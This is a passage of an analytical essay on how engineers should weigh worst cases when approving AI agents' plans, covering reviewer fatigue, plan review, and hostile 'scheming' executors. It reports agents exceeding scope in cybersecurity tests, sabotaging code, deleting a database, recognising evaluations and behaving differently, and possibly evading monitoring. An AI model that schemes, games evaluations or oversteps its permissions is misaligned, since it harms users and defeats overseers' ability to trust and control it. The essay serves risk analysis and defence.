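Whether the cap is sensible depends on how likely a fourth failure is. If each step fails independently with probability 0.02, the chance of exactly k failures is

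C(20, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(20−k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of 20. For zero to three failures this gives 0.6676, 0.2725, 0.0528 and 0.0065, which add up to 0.9994. The chance of more than three is about 0.06%.

| Failures covered | Reserve | Chance that more steps fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 5 | 6% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 15 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 100 | 0% |

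So 85 of the 100 units in the full reserve protect against more than three steps failing, which happens about once in 1,700 runs. The cap also holds up fairly well if the failure rate is underestimated. If the true rate is 5% instead of 2%, more than three steps fail in about 1.6% of runs, which is worse but may still be tolerable.

The saving disappears if the failures have a common cause. Suppose all 20 steps use the same login key, and the key has expired in 2% of runs. Each step still fails 2% of the time and the average overrun is still 2, but now either all the steps fail or none do. The reserve of 15 is too small in 2% of runs, about 33 times as often as before, and raising it to 95 would not lower that rate.

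Even a slight dependence between the steps matters. If they are independent except for a one-in-a-thousand chance that something disables all of them, the chance of exceeding the cap rises from 0.06% to about 0.16%. Most of that risk comes from the shared cause, which the engineer may not have thought of.

Counting causes instead of steps helps, because the expired key is one failure with a cost of 100, and even a budget of one failure has to cover it. The engineer can then deal with the key directly, for example by having the agent test it before the first step.

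A budget of uncertainty, which caps the number of failures considered, saves money when the worst case consists of many small failures at once. It doesn't help with the original deletion plan, because one wrong command is enough to destroy the company's data. Any cap that allows a single failure still gives a worst case of −1,000.

### Questions that nobody reads

An engineer who doesn't want to refuse or narrow a plan can let the agent start and require it to ask before each risky step. This seems to prevent the disaster, but it often causes more than a few interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi's more cautious policy would have required 1,904 questions over 1,209 harmless runs.

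Some users respond by turning off permission prompts. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of their 290 reports of damaged files, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In another 31 reports, the prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands.

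People who leave permission prompts on reject only 3% of them, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. Most prompts concern routine commands, and a careful reader would approve most of them too, so the low rejection rate alone doesn't prove that anybody is careless.

The company therefore ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it was harmless, because only the text had changed.)

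The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 out of 1,053 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

The testers stopped only six dangerous commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Both missed another 110.

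Anthropic produced these results itself and published them while making the automated check the default in its product. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and someone guarding a live database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert than usual, and 13.6% is still far from what a dependable human safeguard would need.

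Reviewers of finished code show a similar pattern over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted. As reviewers gained experience with agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Their reviews also took about three and a half times as long to arrive, which suggests a growing queue rather than closer reading.

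The submissions hadn't become smaller, and approval rates for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. The reviewers may have learned which agents to trust, or they may have been approving out of habit. The study can't show which, but a company that relies on these reviews should want to know.

Asking a reviewer more questions can make the agent less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that the safest policy asks about only some of the agent's actions. The paper simulated the reviewer rather than observing people, but the testers' figures show how this could happen.

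Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous ones during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the agent asks for approval of all 100 and the dangerous actions are evenly spread, the reviewer catches 11% of them. If it asks only about the riskiest 20, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%. Asking less is safer here as long as those 20 include more than about 65% of the dangerous actions.

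Both results are poor, which is a problem for any worst-case review that relies on a person to block a bad step. If that person is likely to say yes to anything by the fiftieth prompt, the dangerous executions are still in the admissible set, and the engineer would be wrong to accept deletion just because the agent must ask first.

### Rules set in advance

Standing rules can save attention because the user decides only once, for example, that the agent may never delete anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people who had no software background. Some approved each of the agent's 18 actions, some left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence.

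The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once setup time was included. People with rules also blocked less overreach than people who reviewed every action, by about 20 percentage points.

This happened mostly because they had put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most actions beyond the assigned task triggered a prompt, and they approved them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead under the rules, a person explicitly approved 133 and the other 15 ran automatically.

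"Ask" is an understandable choice when "never" would block needed work, but it doesn't rule anything out in advance. To change a plan's worst case, a rule has to forbid something, and the engineer has to accept that the agent will sometimes be unable to do useful work.

Inferring a user's preferences from past answers can also go wrong. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer agents' requests. How closely people checked the requests depended partly on time pressure and their trust in the agent. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. A program that turned ten approvals from a tired user into a permanent permission would enlarge the admissible set without anyone having decided to do so.

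### Reviewing the plan instead of the steps

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, 13 times the rate at which they reject permission prompts for single steps.

A job has one plan and perhaps hundreds of commands. The plan arrives before the work starts, when it is easy to change, and describes the job in terms the user understands. A user can object to "delete the old backups" on reading it, but would have to work out what the forty-third shell command is for before objecting to it.

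Still, the 39% shows only that people engage with plans. A user may reject a plan because it uses the wrong software library or does too much at once, and users may ask for plans mainly when they already expect trouble. In its experiment, Anthropic planted dangerous commands in permission prompts, not plans, so the results don't show how many dangerous plans people would catch.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, worked out plans with the agent, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the results. Many put real effort into the plan because it saved them repairs later. One had learned not to let an agent settle open decisions alone, because it would make an important technical choice in one place and a different one hours later.

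They rarely watched the agent while it worked. When they did notice a mistake partway through, they could not reliably correct it, and one developer usually had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. A late objection can therefore waste the whole run, while objecting to the plan takes a few minutes.

Developers often assumed that the agent would do what its plan said, and that if the plan looked good, the work was good too. They also skimmed the output and relied on passing tests as proof that the code was correct. In experiments by Oota and colleagues, agents followed their declared plans in only 12% to 68% of runs, so trusting the plan is risky.

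Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when people gave agents smaller jobs. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the small jobs were one reason the developers saw little need to watch the agents. Agents now work for hours at a time, which makes following every step even less practical.

Together, these results favour having a person review the plan and software block any step outside it. People still raise objections when they review a plan, but they are bad at noticing steps that depart from it. For the storage bill, the engineer would spend ten minutes reviewing the list of folders and the cut-off date, and the file system would block any deletion outside those limits.

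Users also need a way to tell the agent how much they are refusing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let users distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. If the engineer rejects a command that deletes a folder, the agent may reasonably look for another command that does the same thing, unless the engineer has made clear that the objection is to deleting the folder.

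### Making a refusal cheap

A refusal is much less disruptive if the agent can recover from it without a person. When Anthropic's automated check blocks an action, it returns the reason and the agent looks for a safer way to continue, so a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

This affects how strict the check should be. Anthropic tested an earlier two-stage version, in which a quick filter errs towards blocking and a slower model then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged.

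| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The harmless actions were 10,000 real ones by Anthropic's staff. The dangerous ones were only 52 cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help, so the figures in the last column are rough. Out of 1,000 harmless actions, the quick filter would block 85 and the full system 4. Anthropic chose the full system, which is understandable for ordinary coding. For actions that nobody can undo, the quick filter may be better because it would miss fewer than half as many dangerous actions, though it would cause 81 extra retries per 1,000 harmless ones.

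In most of the misses, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it could take "clean up" as permission for a destructive command that the user had never mentioned. A stricter rule for which executions an approval covers would have caught these cases.

An agent can avoid many refusals if it knows the rules while planning. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia to test this. Prudentia works within a security system that labels all data as trusted or untrusted, and treats anything partly based on untrusted data as untrusted. The agent may take consequential actions, such as sending money, without approval only if it hasn't read untrusted text. Otherwise a person must approve them.

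To avoid restricting the agent's later actions, the system hides untrusted text, such as the body of an email, behind a placeholder. The agent can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the text. Once it opens the text, it needs approval for later consequential actions, because the text might contain planted instructions.

Earlier agents of this kind weren't given the rules. They would open an email they didn't need to read and then have one action after another blocked. Prudentia is given each tool's rule in the tool's description. Before opening hidden text, it has to explain why it needs the text and list the actions it plans to take afterwards. If it only has to report what an email contains, it can open the email without asking anyone.

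Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for the text. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. An agent that simply opens the email needs ten approvals. Prudentia can ask the user once whether the email is trustworthy, and then do all ten tasks.

On AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues compared it with an agent that asks before every consequential action and with FIDES, an existing system that hides untrusted text but doesn't tell the agent the rules. Each cell gives the total number of approvals on the tasks the agent completed, then the share of all tasks it completed without any approval.

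| Model | Always asks | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4; 28.0% | 7.8; 50.3% | 23.8; 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.2; 24.3% | 18.8; 50.1% | 16.4; 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 48.6; 32.8% | 36.8; 53.2% | 19.2; 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0; 35.1% | 41.3; 57.1% | 7.3; 72.7% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed 7.3 approvals, compared with 41.3 for FIDES, and completed slightly more tasks overall (80.0% against 78.9%). With GPT-4o, the oldest and weakest planner of the four, Prudentia did worse than FIDES on both measures in the table. Planning around rules seems to require a fairly capable model, which today's agents have.

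Prudentia's worst-case approval takes extra work. With o4-mini, Prudentia averaged 7.9 turns on a banking task, compared with 3.4 for FIDES. With GPT-4o, the cost of a banking task rose from 1.5 cents to 3.9 cents, though both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of a minute of an engineer's time.

The comparison assumes that the person always answers correctly, which the tester study makes hard to believe. Asking fewer questions should help, but each answer matters more. A user who vouches for the to-do email gives up the chance to stop any of the ten actions, or an eleventh that an attacker has hidden in the list. That single approval has a much larger admissible set than any of the ten it replaces, so the trade is good only if the user reads the email properly instead of clicking out of habit.

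The guarantee also covers only planted instructions. An agent that misunderstands a trustworthy request can still delete the wrong files without breaking a rule.

### The worst case of doing nothing

The storage table gives refusal a value of 0 in every case, which assumes that nothing gets worse if the engineer refuses. This is often roughly true, but not always. Suppose the disk is nearly full, and the company's shop will stop taking orders when it fills up, a loss of 200. Archiving moves the old files elsewhere and frees enough space.

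| Decision | Worst case with room on the disk | Worst case with the disk nearly full |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Archive | −1 | −1 |
| Refuse | 0 | −200 |

Maximin now selects archiving, the plan it rejected before. Worst-case reasoning can favour acting once the engineer also considers the worst outcome of refusing a plan. The common complaint that it always leads to inaction assumes that inaction is safe.

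With a floor of −5, refusing now fails the test while archiving passes. If the agent had offered only the deletion plan, both deleting and refusing would fail, and the engineer couldn't use the floor to choose between them. Refusing would still have the better worst case, at −200 against −1,000, but the sensible response is to look for another way to free space.

Refusing a plan can also be followed by any number of disasters, so the engineer should count only harms that the decision could change. The building might burn down whether the engineer says yes or no, and if the fire counts under every option, all the worst cases are equally bad and the rule gives no reason to choose one over another. The full disk counts because archiving would prevent it. The fire doesn't, unless the plan would have put a copy of the files in another building.

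The argument from inaction is strongest when harm comes quickly and nobody else can prevent it. Most refusals only cause a delay, since the agent can propose something else within minutes. If the disk has six hours left, an engineer who turns down the deletion plan at ten in the morning has plenty of time to approve a better one. But if the agent asks at three in the morning, while the engineer is asleep, getting no answer can be as harmful as a refusal.

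The agent still shouldn't treat silence as consent. Instead, the engineer can approve a narrow emergency action in advance, such as moving last year's logs to a named backup disk if the main disk is more than 95% full. The worst execution of that plan is easy to check.

Overcaution is also easy to overlook because it leaves little evidence. A deleted database produces an incident report with the approver's name on it, but hardly anyone traces a missed deadline to a plan refused a month earlier. Reviewers therefore have a personal reason to refuse, even when approval would be better for the company.

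A company can measure some of this loss by running a sample of its refused plans on a copy of its data to see how much useful work the refusals prevented. A successful trial wouldn't show that a refusal was a mistake, because a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster will nearly always look fine in a trial.

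## When the executor may be working against the reviewer

A failing disk or a careless agent can reasonably be described as having a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing disaster, because nothing steers either towards it. But an agent that is trying to do damage will look for the destructive execution and choose it.

Suppose a plan lets an agent delete any one of 4,112 files, and only one of them is irreplaceable. An agent that picks at random has about a 0.02% chance of deleting that file, but an agent that wants to hurt the company and knows which file matters will always delete it.

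Partial safeguards also protect much less against an opponent than against accidents. If ten of a plan's 10,000 executions are ruinous and the engineer blocks nine of them, the risk from random choice falls by nine tenths, but an opponent who can find the tenth is as dangerous as before. The rarity of harmful executions is therefore a good argument for approving a plan only when the concern is accidents.

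Training doesn't normally search for the most harmful agent it could produce, so how often it produces hostile agents matters. The engineer can estimate the probability that the agent is hostile, however roughly, while still assuming that a hostile agent would cause as much harm as it could.

### When the worst case is also the forecast

Game theorists call a game *zero-sum* if whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose the engineer has time to back up only one of two folders before an agent starts work. Losing the payroll folder without a backup costs 30, losing the photo folder without one costs 10, and losing a folder that has a backup costs nothing. The agent will delete one folder and wants to do as much damage as it can. These are the values to the engineer:

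| | Agent deletes payroll | Agent deletes photos |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer backs up payroll | 0 | −10 |
| Engineer backs up photos | −30 | 0 |

If the agent can see which folder has a backup, it deletes the other one. The engineer loses 10 by backing up payroll and 30 by backing up the photos, so the maximin choice is to back up payroll. The agent then deletes the photos, and the engineer gets the worst-case payoff of −10.

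If the agent can't see the backup, the engineer can do better by choosing at random. Backing up payroll with probability 3/4 gives an average loss of 30 × 1/4 = 7.5 if the agent deletes payroll, and 10 × 3/4 = 7.5 if it deletes the photos. If the agent also chooses at random, deleting payroll with probability 1/4, the engineer loses 7.5 on average whichever folder has the backup.

These two numbers match because of the *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices, the highest average result one player can guarantee equals the lowest average the other can hold them to, as long as both can randomise. Against a competent opponent, −7.5 is therefore both the engineer's worst case and the right forecast. Wald advised behaving as if Nature wanted to maximise the risk, which treats every decision as a game of this kind. Harsanyi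 could fairly object that Nature has no such aim, but that objection doesn't apply to a hostile agent.

Approving a plan is like the version in which the agent can see the backup, because the agent knows what the engineer has approved before it picks an execution. An opponent will therefore pick the permitted execution with the lowest value. If the agent is certain to be an opponent, a plan's expected value equals the value of its worst permitted execution, so the expected-execution rule and the worst-case rule agree about every plan.

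Now suppose the agent only wants to free as much space as possible, and the photos take up far more room than the payroll. It deletes the photos whatever the engineer does. An engineer who knows this backs up the photos and loses nothing, while one who randomises as before loses 7.5 on average. The agent's aims differ from the engineer's but aren't the opposite of them, so an engineer who follows maximin sometimes backs up the payroll folder when the agent won't delete it.

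To take advantage of this, the engineer needs some confidence about what the agent wants. If the agent is hostile and can see the backup, backing up the photos leads to a loss of 30. Backing up payroll leads to a loss of 10 whether or not the agent is hostile. The engineer should therefore back up the photos only if the chance of a hostile agent is below one in three.

### How much suspicion justifies narrowing a plan

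The same kind of calculation works for the storage bill. Let q be the probability that the executor picks the worst admissible execution. Otherwise it behaves as in the storage table, where deleting is worth 7.52 on average and archiving 5.65. The expected values are:

- Delete: (1 − q) × 7.52 − q × 1,000
- Archive: (1 − q) × 5.65 − q × 1
- Refuse: 0

| q | Delete | Archive | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
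| 0 | 7.52 | 5.65 | Delete |
| 0.1% | 6.51 | 5.64 | Delete |
| 1% | −2.56 | 5.58 | Archive |
| 10% | −93.23 | 4.99 | Archive |
| 50% | −496.24 | 2.33 | Archive |
| 90% | −899.25 | −0.34 | Refuse |

Deleting and archiving are equally good when (1 − q) × 1.87 = q × 999, which gives q ≈ 0.19%, or about one in 535. The expected value of archiving falls to zero when (1 − q) × 5.65 = q, which gives q ≈ 85%.

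The two thresholds are so far apart because the two choices trade expected value for very different reductions in possible loss. Choosing to archive lowers expected value by 1.87 and the possible loss by 999, so it is worthwhile even at a very low level of suspicion. Refusing to archive lowers expected value by 5.65 and removes a possible loss of only 1. The engineer therefore has good reason to narrow this plan on a small suspicion, but not to refuse the narrow version even on a large one.

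This is useful because people disagree widely about how likely an agent is to be hostile. An engineer who puts q at 0.5% and one who puts it at 50% would both archive. An engineer who followed Gilboa and Schmeidler and considered every value of q from 0 to 50% would also archive.

These figures assume that something other than the agent's goodwill blocks deletion. If nothing does, a hostile agent can cause a loss of 1,000 under either plan. Archiving is then worse than deleting at every value of q below 100%, because it saves less and doesn't stop a hostile agent. The engineer's best policy would be to approve deletion while q is below about 0.75% and to refuse both plans above that. Approving a narrow plan that the engineer can't enforce therefore gives no protection against a hostile agent, although the wording may still help an honest agent avoid mistakes.

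q is the chance of an attack on this particular job. If the engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is hostile, and that a hostile agent would attack one job in 100, then q is 0.05% and deleting is still the better choice. But a hostile agent chooses which jobs to attack, so the average of one in 100 is too low an estimate for the job that exposes the company's most valuable data.

### Why a good record may not lower the suspicion

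Watching an agent for a while is a poor way to detect a *scheming executor*, an agent that hides aims opposed to the reviewer's and acts on them when it expects to succeed.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the agent is scheming after the engineer has seen its record are

odds before × P(record if scheming) / P(record if not scheming)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. A clean record lowers the suspicion only if a scheming agent would be less likely than an honest one to produce it. Suppose the engineer starts with a 1% suspicion and then sees 300 clean jobs. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume an honest agent's record is always clean.

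| How a scheming agent would behave | Chance of 300 clean jobs | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks one job in 100, watched or not | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| Attacks one job in 1,000, watched or not | 74% | 0.74% |
| Never attacks while it expects to be caught | 100% | 1% |

In the last row the likelihood ratio is 1, so 3,000 or 30,000 clean jobs would make no difference. If honest agents sometimes make mistakes, a spotless record could even be slight evidence of dishonesty, because an agent trying to win trust may take more care. The rule of three doesn't help either, since it assumes that the failure rate will stay the same after the test.

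*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* has the same difficulty when it suggests that someone who faces many similar decisions could try both delegating and deciding alone, and learn which works better. In the paper's early simulations, a standard learning method settled on the best choice. But this approach works only if the average value of delegating stays stable, and a scheming executor would be useful on small jobs and ruinous on an important one. The paper does say that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

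Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. The company thinks its models may do this more consistently, and understand more about how it monitors them, than its researchers believe. This makes it harder to assume that an agent will behave elsewhere as it does in a test, though it doesn't show that the models behave well in order to attack later.

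A good record is stronger evidence if the agent can't hide what it is doing. An agent that schemes clumsily will eventually plan something where its supervisors can see it, so the likelihood ratio drops below 1 and a long clean record is some evidence that the agent isn't scheming. Anthropic relies heavily on this argument. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outsider's summary of the company's August 2026 risk assessment, the central claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. Several later claims treat the absence of observed scheming as evidence that there isn't any, which is sound only if the central claim is true.

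This argument is reasonable, but it gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its own limitations stronger covert capabilities than expected and the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow. A clean record from last year's agent may be poor evidence about its successor, even if it was good evidence about that agent.

### How likely scheming is now

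Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a subjective probability of about 25% that a certain kind of model would perform well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or other AIs. The estimate is for models that pursue goals coherently, understand their own situation, are somewhat more capable than a human, and have been trained by the standard methods, including human feedback, on varied, long, real-world tasks.

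This isn't an estimate of q, because a model with that strategy might see nothing to gain from wrecking a storage job and so do it properly. But Carlsmith points out that a model can deceive people without scheming in this sense. For example, a model that cares only about its reward for the current task may fake good behaviour to get it, especially if the task is long. Power-seeking models that aren't gaming their training may also have reasons to deceive. An engineer's q should include these cases, because the files are lost whatever the agent's aim was.

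In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic later repeated the higher rating for Claude Fable 5.1 and attributed it to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

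Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four break-ins to outside systems that the company's earlier scans had found. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other case as serious.

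The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a worse result when it tasked Claude Mythos 5 with retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's general-release models were off.

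These incidents are serious, but an agent doesn't need a hidden hostile aim to behave this way; it may only be too determined to finish its task. *making sense of the misalignment risk model* reports that in August, Anthropic didn't think its models were misaligned beyond trying to do a good job at the task. The company had seen no evidence of covert misalignment, though it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK tests. It also seems to have reconsidered how to describe such incidents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming a misconfiguration instead of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back.

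*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes cases in which leading models, acting as autonomous agents, sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled material. Sabotage is much closer to what a worst-case reviewer fears than overreach is. These are case studies, though, which can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

Outside reviewers have had limited material to work with. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Mowshowitz says the reviewers questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk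 is low.

The engineer can't get q from any of these ratings. Anthropic's "low" refers to the risk of catastrophes, such as an AI tampering with safety research or with decisions inside a major government, so one company's lost files wouldn't count towards it. The rating also combines the chance that a model is misaligned with the chance that the misalignment leads to harm that nobody stops, so it can be low even if misbehaviour is fairly common.

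But the engineer only needs to know whether q is between one in 535 and 85%. The evidence is far too imprecise to rule out a q of one in 535, and nothing in it suggests a q near 85%, which is enough to choose archiving.

### Many copies of one model

A company that uses one agent for the storage bill will probably use copies of the same model elsewhere. These copies come from the same training, so if one has a hidden aim, the others probably have it too. By contrast, one dishonest employee doesn't imply that the others are dishonest, because people in different departments usually have different motives.

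Suppose 100 copies each carry out the broad deletion plan for a different department, and q is 0.5% for each. If hostility is independent across copies, there is about a 39% chance of at least one attack and almost no chance of more than a few. If all the copies share the same aims and act on them under the same conditions, there is a 0.5% chance that all 100 attack at once. The average loss from attacks is 500 in both cases, but in the second the actual loss is either zero or 100,000.

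Adding a second copy as a precaution also helps less than it seems to. Suppose two agents must both approve a deletion, and each has a 0.5% chance of being hostile. The chance that both are hostile is one in 40,000 if those chances are independent, but it may be close to one in 200 if the agents are copies of the same model.

Anthropic's risk assessment distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which shows up across a wide range of inputs, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which shows up only for specific ones. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed very unlikely. As *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, the arguments are weaker for context-dependent misalignment because it appears more rarely. That rarity is not necessarily reassuring for a company with 100 copies, because all of them could behave well for a year and then meet the same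 triggering circumstance in the same week, for instance when every department closes its accounts.

One advantage of shared aims is that if someone notices one copy attacking, the company learns something about all the copies and can stop the rest. This helps when attacks come one after another, but not when they happen at the same time.

An engineer who reviews each department's plan separately will miss this, because no single plan has a worst case below −1,000. Many companies could survive losing one department's files but not every department's, so the company should also look at the worst case of all the approvals together, which is −100,000 for deletion and −100 for archiving with deletion blocked.

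### Executions the reviewer never listed

A reviewer can look for the worst execution only among those that someone has thought of or that a checker's model covers. If that list is incomplete, the plan's worst case may look better than it is, but never worse.

Missing a possible execution is often tolerable when the agent is honest, because an execution nobody thought of may be strange enough that the agent is unlikely to stumble on it. The junctions in the test copy show that this isn't always so. With a hostile agent, the risk depends on whether the agent can find the execution. The airline agent that upgraded a customer to business class so it could cancel the booking wasn't hostile, and it still found a route the policy wasn't meant to allow.

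More capable agents are better at finding such routes. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it noted that the model's skill at software engineering and cybersecurity made it more capable of working around restrictions. It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic didn't think the errors posed a significant safety risk at that level of capability, but said the same rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable models.

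Greater capability therefore favors deleting by reducing mistakes, but favors archiving by increasing the damage a hostile agent could do. Suppose a better agent is careless only 0.5% of the time instead of 4.9%, and careful in the other 4.4%. Deleting is then worth 8.84 and archiving 5.96, and the suspicion needed to justify archiving rises from 0.19% to about 0.29%. Now suppose that the better agent, if hostile, could also find an execution that does 10,000 in damage instead of 1,000. The threshold then falls to about 0.03%, or one in 3,500, because the tenfold increase in possible damage outweighs the benefit of fewer mistakes.

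This is a reason to prefer limiting the agent's effects over listing forbidden commands. If the agent can't reach the backup at all, the engineer doesn't have to think of every command that could damage it. The engineer still has to be right that the agent can't reach it, but that is a testable claim about the machine.

### The case for delegating anyway

People often hand decisions to others whose aims differ from their own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives the example of a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay. The client may still be better off, because the adviser knows more. The paper argues that people can likewise benefit from delegating to a misaligned AI agent, and weighs the agent's alignment against its *accuracy* (how good its beliefs are) and its *reach* (which options it has).

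In one of its examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. She opens it and makes 2 on average. Bob can first learn one value that isn't in the box, but opening it is equally likely to be worth 4 more or 3 less to him than to her. If Alice lets Bob decide, she averages about 1.92, because his better information doesn't quite make up for his different preferences.

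The other result is possible too. A second box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225. Opening it loses 12.50 on average, so Alice leaves it closed. Bob again learns one value that isn't in the box, but he is more cautious than Alice and weighs each gain or loss by its square root. He opens the box after ruling out −400 or 25, and otherwise leaves it closed. Alice then gains about 23 on average, although Bob doesn't share her attitude to risk. (The paper also has her pay Bob $50 and still recommends delegating, but a fee of that size is more than the whole gain.)

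Reach can matter even when accuracy and alignment are the same. In a third example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, but Alice can draw from three boxes and Bob from five, including two good ones she can't reach. She averages 0.67 per box and he averages 1.90, so she would gain by letting him act for her even if he kept 1 each time.

These examples are a fair argument against refusing to use an agent just because its aims aren't perfect. In the storage bill example, the engineer doesn't know which files each team still needs, and an agent that finds out can save money that the engineer couldn't.

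Bob is only mildly misaligned, though. He wants somewhat different things from Alice, but he isn't waiting for a box worth destroying. The paper briefly considers an agent that tries to make Alice's payoff as low as possible, and says that delegating can still be right if the worst of its options is better for her than the best of her own. This is a worst-case test, so at the hostile extreme the arguments for delegation and for worst-case review lead to the same recommendation.

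With the nearly full disk, for example, refusing leads to a loss of 200, while the worst outcome the archive plan permits is a loss of 1, so even an agent known to be hostile could be worth using. The engineer would have to block deletion and notice in time if the agent did nothing, since a hostile agent could also let the disk fill up.

So the paper's case for delegating only some decisions is mostly a case for narrow approvals, because a reviewer who narrows a plan chooses which decisions to delegate.

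### Deterrence and limited ability

A hostile agent may also decide that an attack isn't worth the risk. Suppose it gains g if an attack succeeds and loses c if someone catches it, perhaps because its developer would retrain it or stop using it. If the chance of being caught is p, attacking pays only when

(1 − p) × g > p × c

If being caught is nine times as bad for the agent as success is good, it attacks only when p, the chance of being caught, is below 10%. A company that would probably notice an attack therefore faces a lower q, even though it hasn't changed what the agent wants.

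This is one reason not to assume that every hostile agent will choose the worst execution today. For a routine storage job, g is probably small, and an agent with long-term aims would be foolish to risk discovery over some old log files. But the same reasoning makes the good record less informative. An agent that behaves well because it fears discovery looks the same as an honest one, and it will stop behaving well when p falls or g rises. Deterrence may also fail if the agent expects its developer to replace it soon, because it then has less to lose.

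Anthropic's risk assessment contains a related argument, which *making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises. A model that set out to do harm would probably try more than once, and many of the attempts would happen where the company monitors. On this argument, the company would probably detect at least one attempt and then probably prevent the catastrophe. If the company notices each attempt with an independent probability of 20%, it has about an 89% chance of noticing at least one of ten attempts.

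The argument from limited ability is similar. A large catastrophe would require a model to get many things right in a row, and the assessment concludes that current models aren't capable enough to do this. If a scheme needs ten steps and the model has an independent 80% chance of completing each one, it completes all ten about 11% of the time.

Both arguments are reassuring about slow, complicated sabotage, but much less so about the storage bill example, where an attack needs only one step and the company has only one chance to notice it. With the same figures, the attack succeeds 80% of the time, and the company notices it 20% of the time, possibly after the files are gone. The agent that deleted a production database and its backups took about nine seconds and, as far as anyone knows, wasn't trying to do harm.
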